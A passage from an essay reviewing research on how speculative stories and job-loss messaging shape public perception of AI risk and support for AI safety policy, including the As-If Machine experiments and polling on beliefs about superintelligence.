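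Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a larger effect for satellite security because it divides people less. They had also replaced a two-question measure of policy views with a more sensitive seven-question one, so some of the difference may come from the measurement. The expert's story on science funding was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, not about the delayed appointment, so that comparison mixes the effects of personal writing and a different plot.

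Nobody in these experiments wrote about superintelligence, so using the machine for the Singularity is untested. It has some promise because the machine made risks feel closer even to people with unfavourable views of AI. A sceptical accountant, for example, could write about the week her firm gives most of her work to an AI system, setting the story in her own office with her own clients.

Superintelligence would be much harder to write about than satellite failures, which experts can describe because people know what satellites do. Vinge thought nobody could describe life after superhuman intelligence, so the machine would have to invent most of the details. Readers would find the invented details just as personal as accurate ones.

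A risk can feel close without seeming likely. The As-If Machine starts from the assumption that the event has happened, and the experiments measured how relevant it felt and which policies people supported. A participant could find her satellite story moving and still think such an attack improbable. Ashkinaze and colleagues include a sample scenario in which gravity stops working, and if the machine can make that feel personal, the feeling is not evidence that the event will occur.

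*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) tested stories about AI. People who read no story mostly named a few kinds of harm, such as worse health or loss of privacy. Those who read a story named a wider range, and those who also discussed it named the widest. The paper measures this range with entropy, and its figures are equivalent to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 kinds of harm respectively. Stories can therefore help people think of possibilities they would have missed. This might make superintelligence seem less absurd, but it doesn't show which possibilities are probable.

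### Support without belief

A message about jobs can persuade people to support new laws to control AI without changing their minds about superintelligence or the Singularity, because office software can put people out of work without being more intelligent than they are. National polls are consistent with this. Between 2023 and 2026, more Americans came to expect AI to reduce jobs, but belief that it would eventually become more intelligent than people did not rise.

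This may not matter to campaigners who mainly want laws. Engagious found that participants supported all six safety measures it tested, such as a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help control more dangerous systems. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

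They also admit that the plan could stall at minor measures, such as age limits for chatbots. People who support action because they worry about jobs may want policies that have no bearing on superintelligence. Battiston and colleagues offered their participants policies that included a tax on robots, a higher minimum wage and more training. A government could adopt all of these without restricting the most advanced AI research. If it later proposed to restrict that research, voters who had been promised protection for their jobs might see no reason for it.

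An advocate who wants to change beliefs has to measure beliefs as well as support for new laws. A message about jobs could raise that support and leave people as sceptical of the Singularity as they were before.
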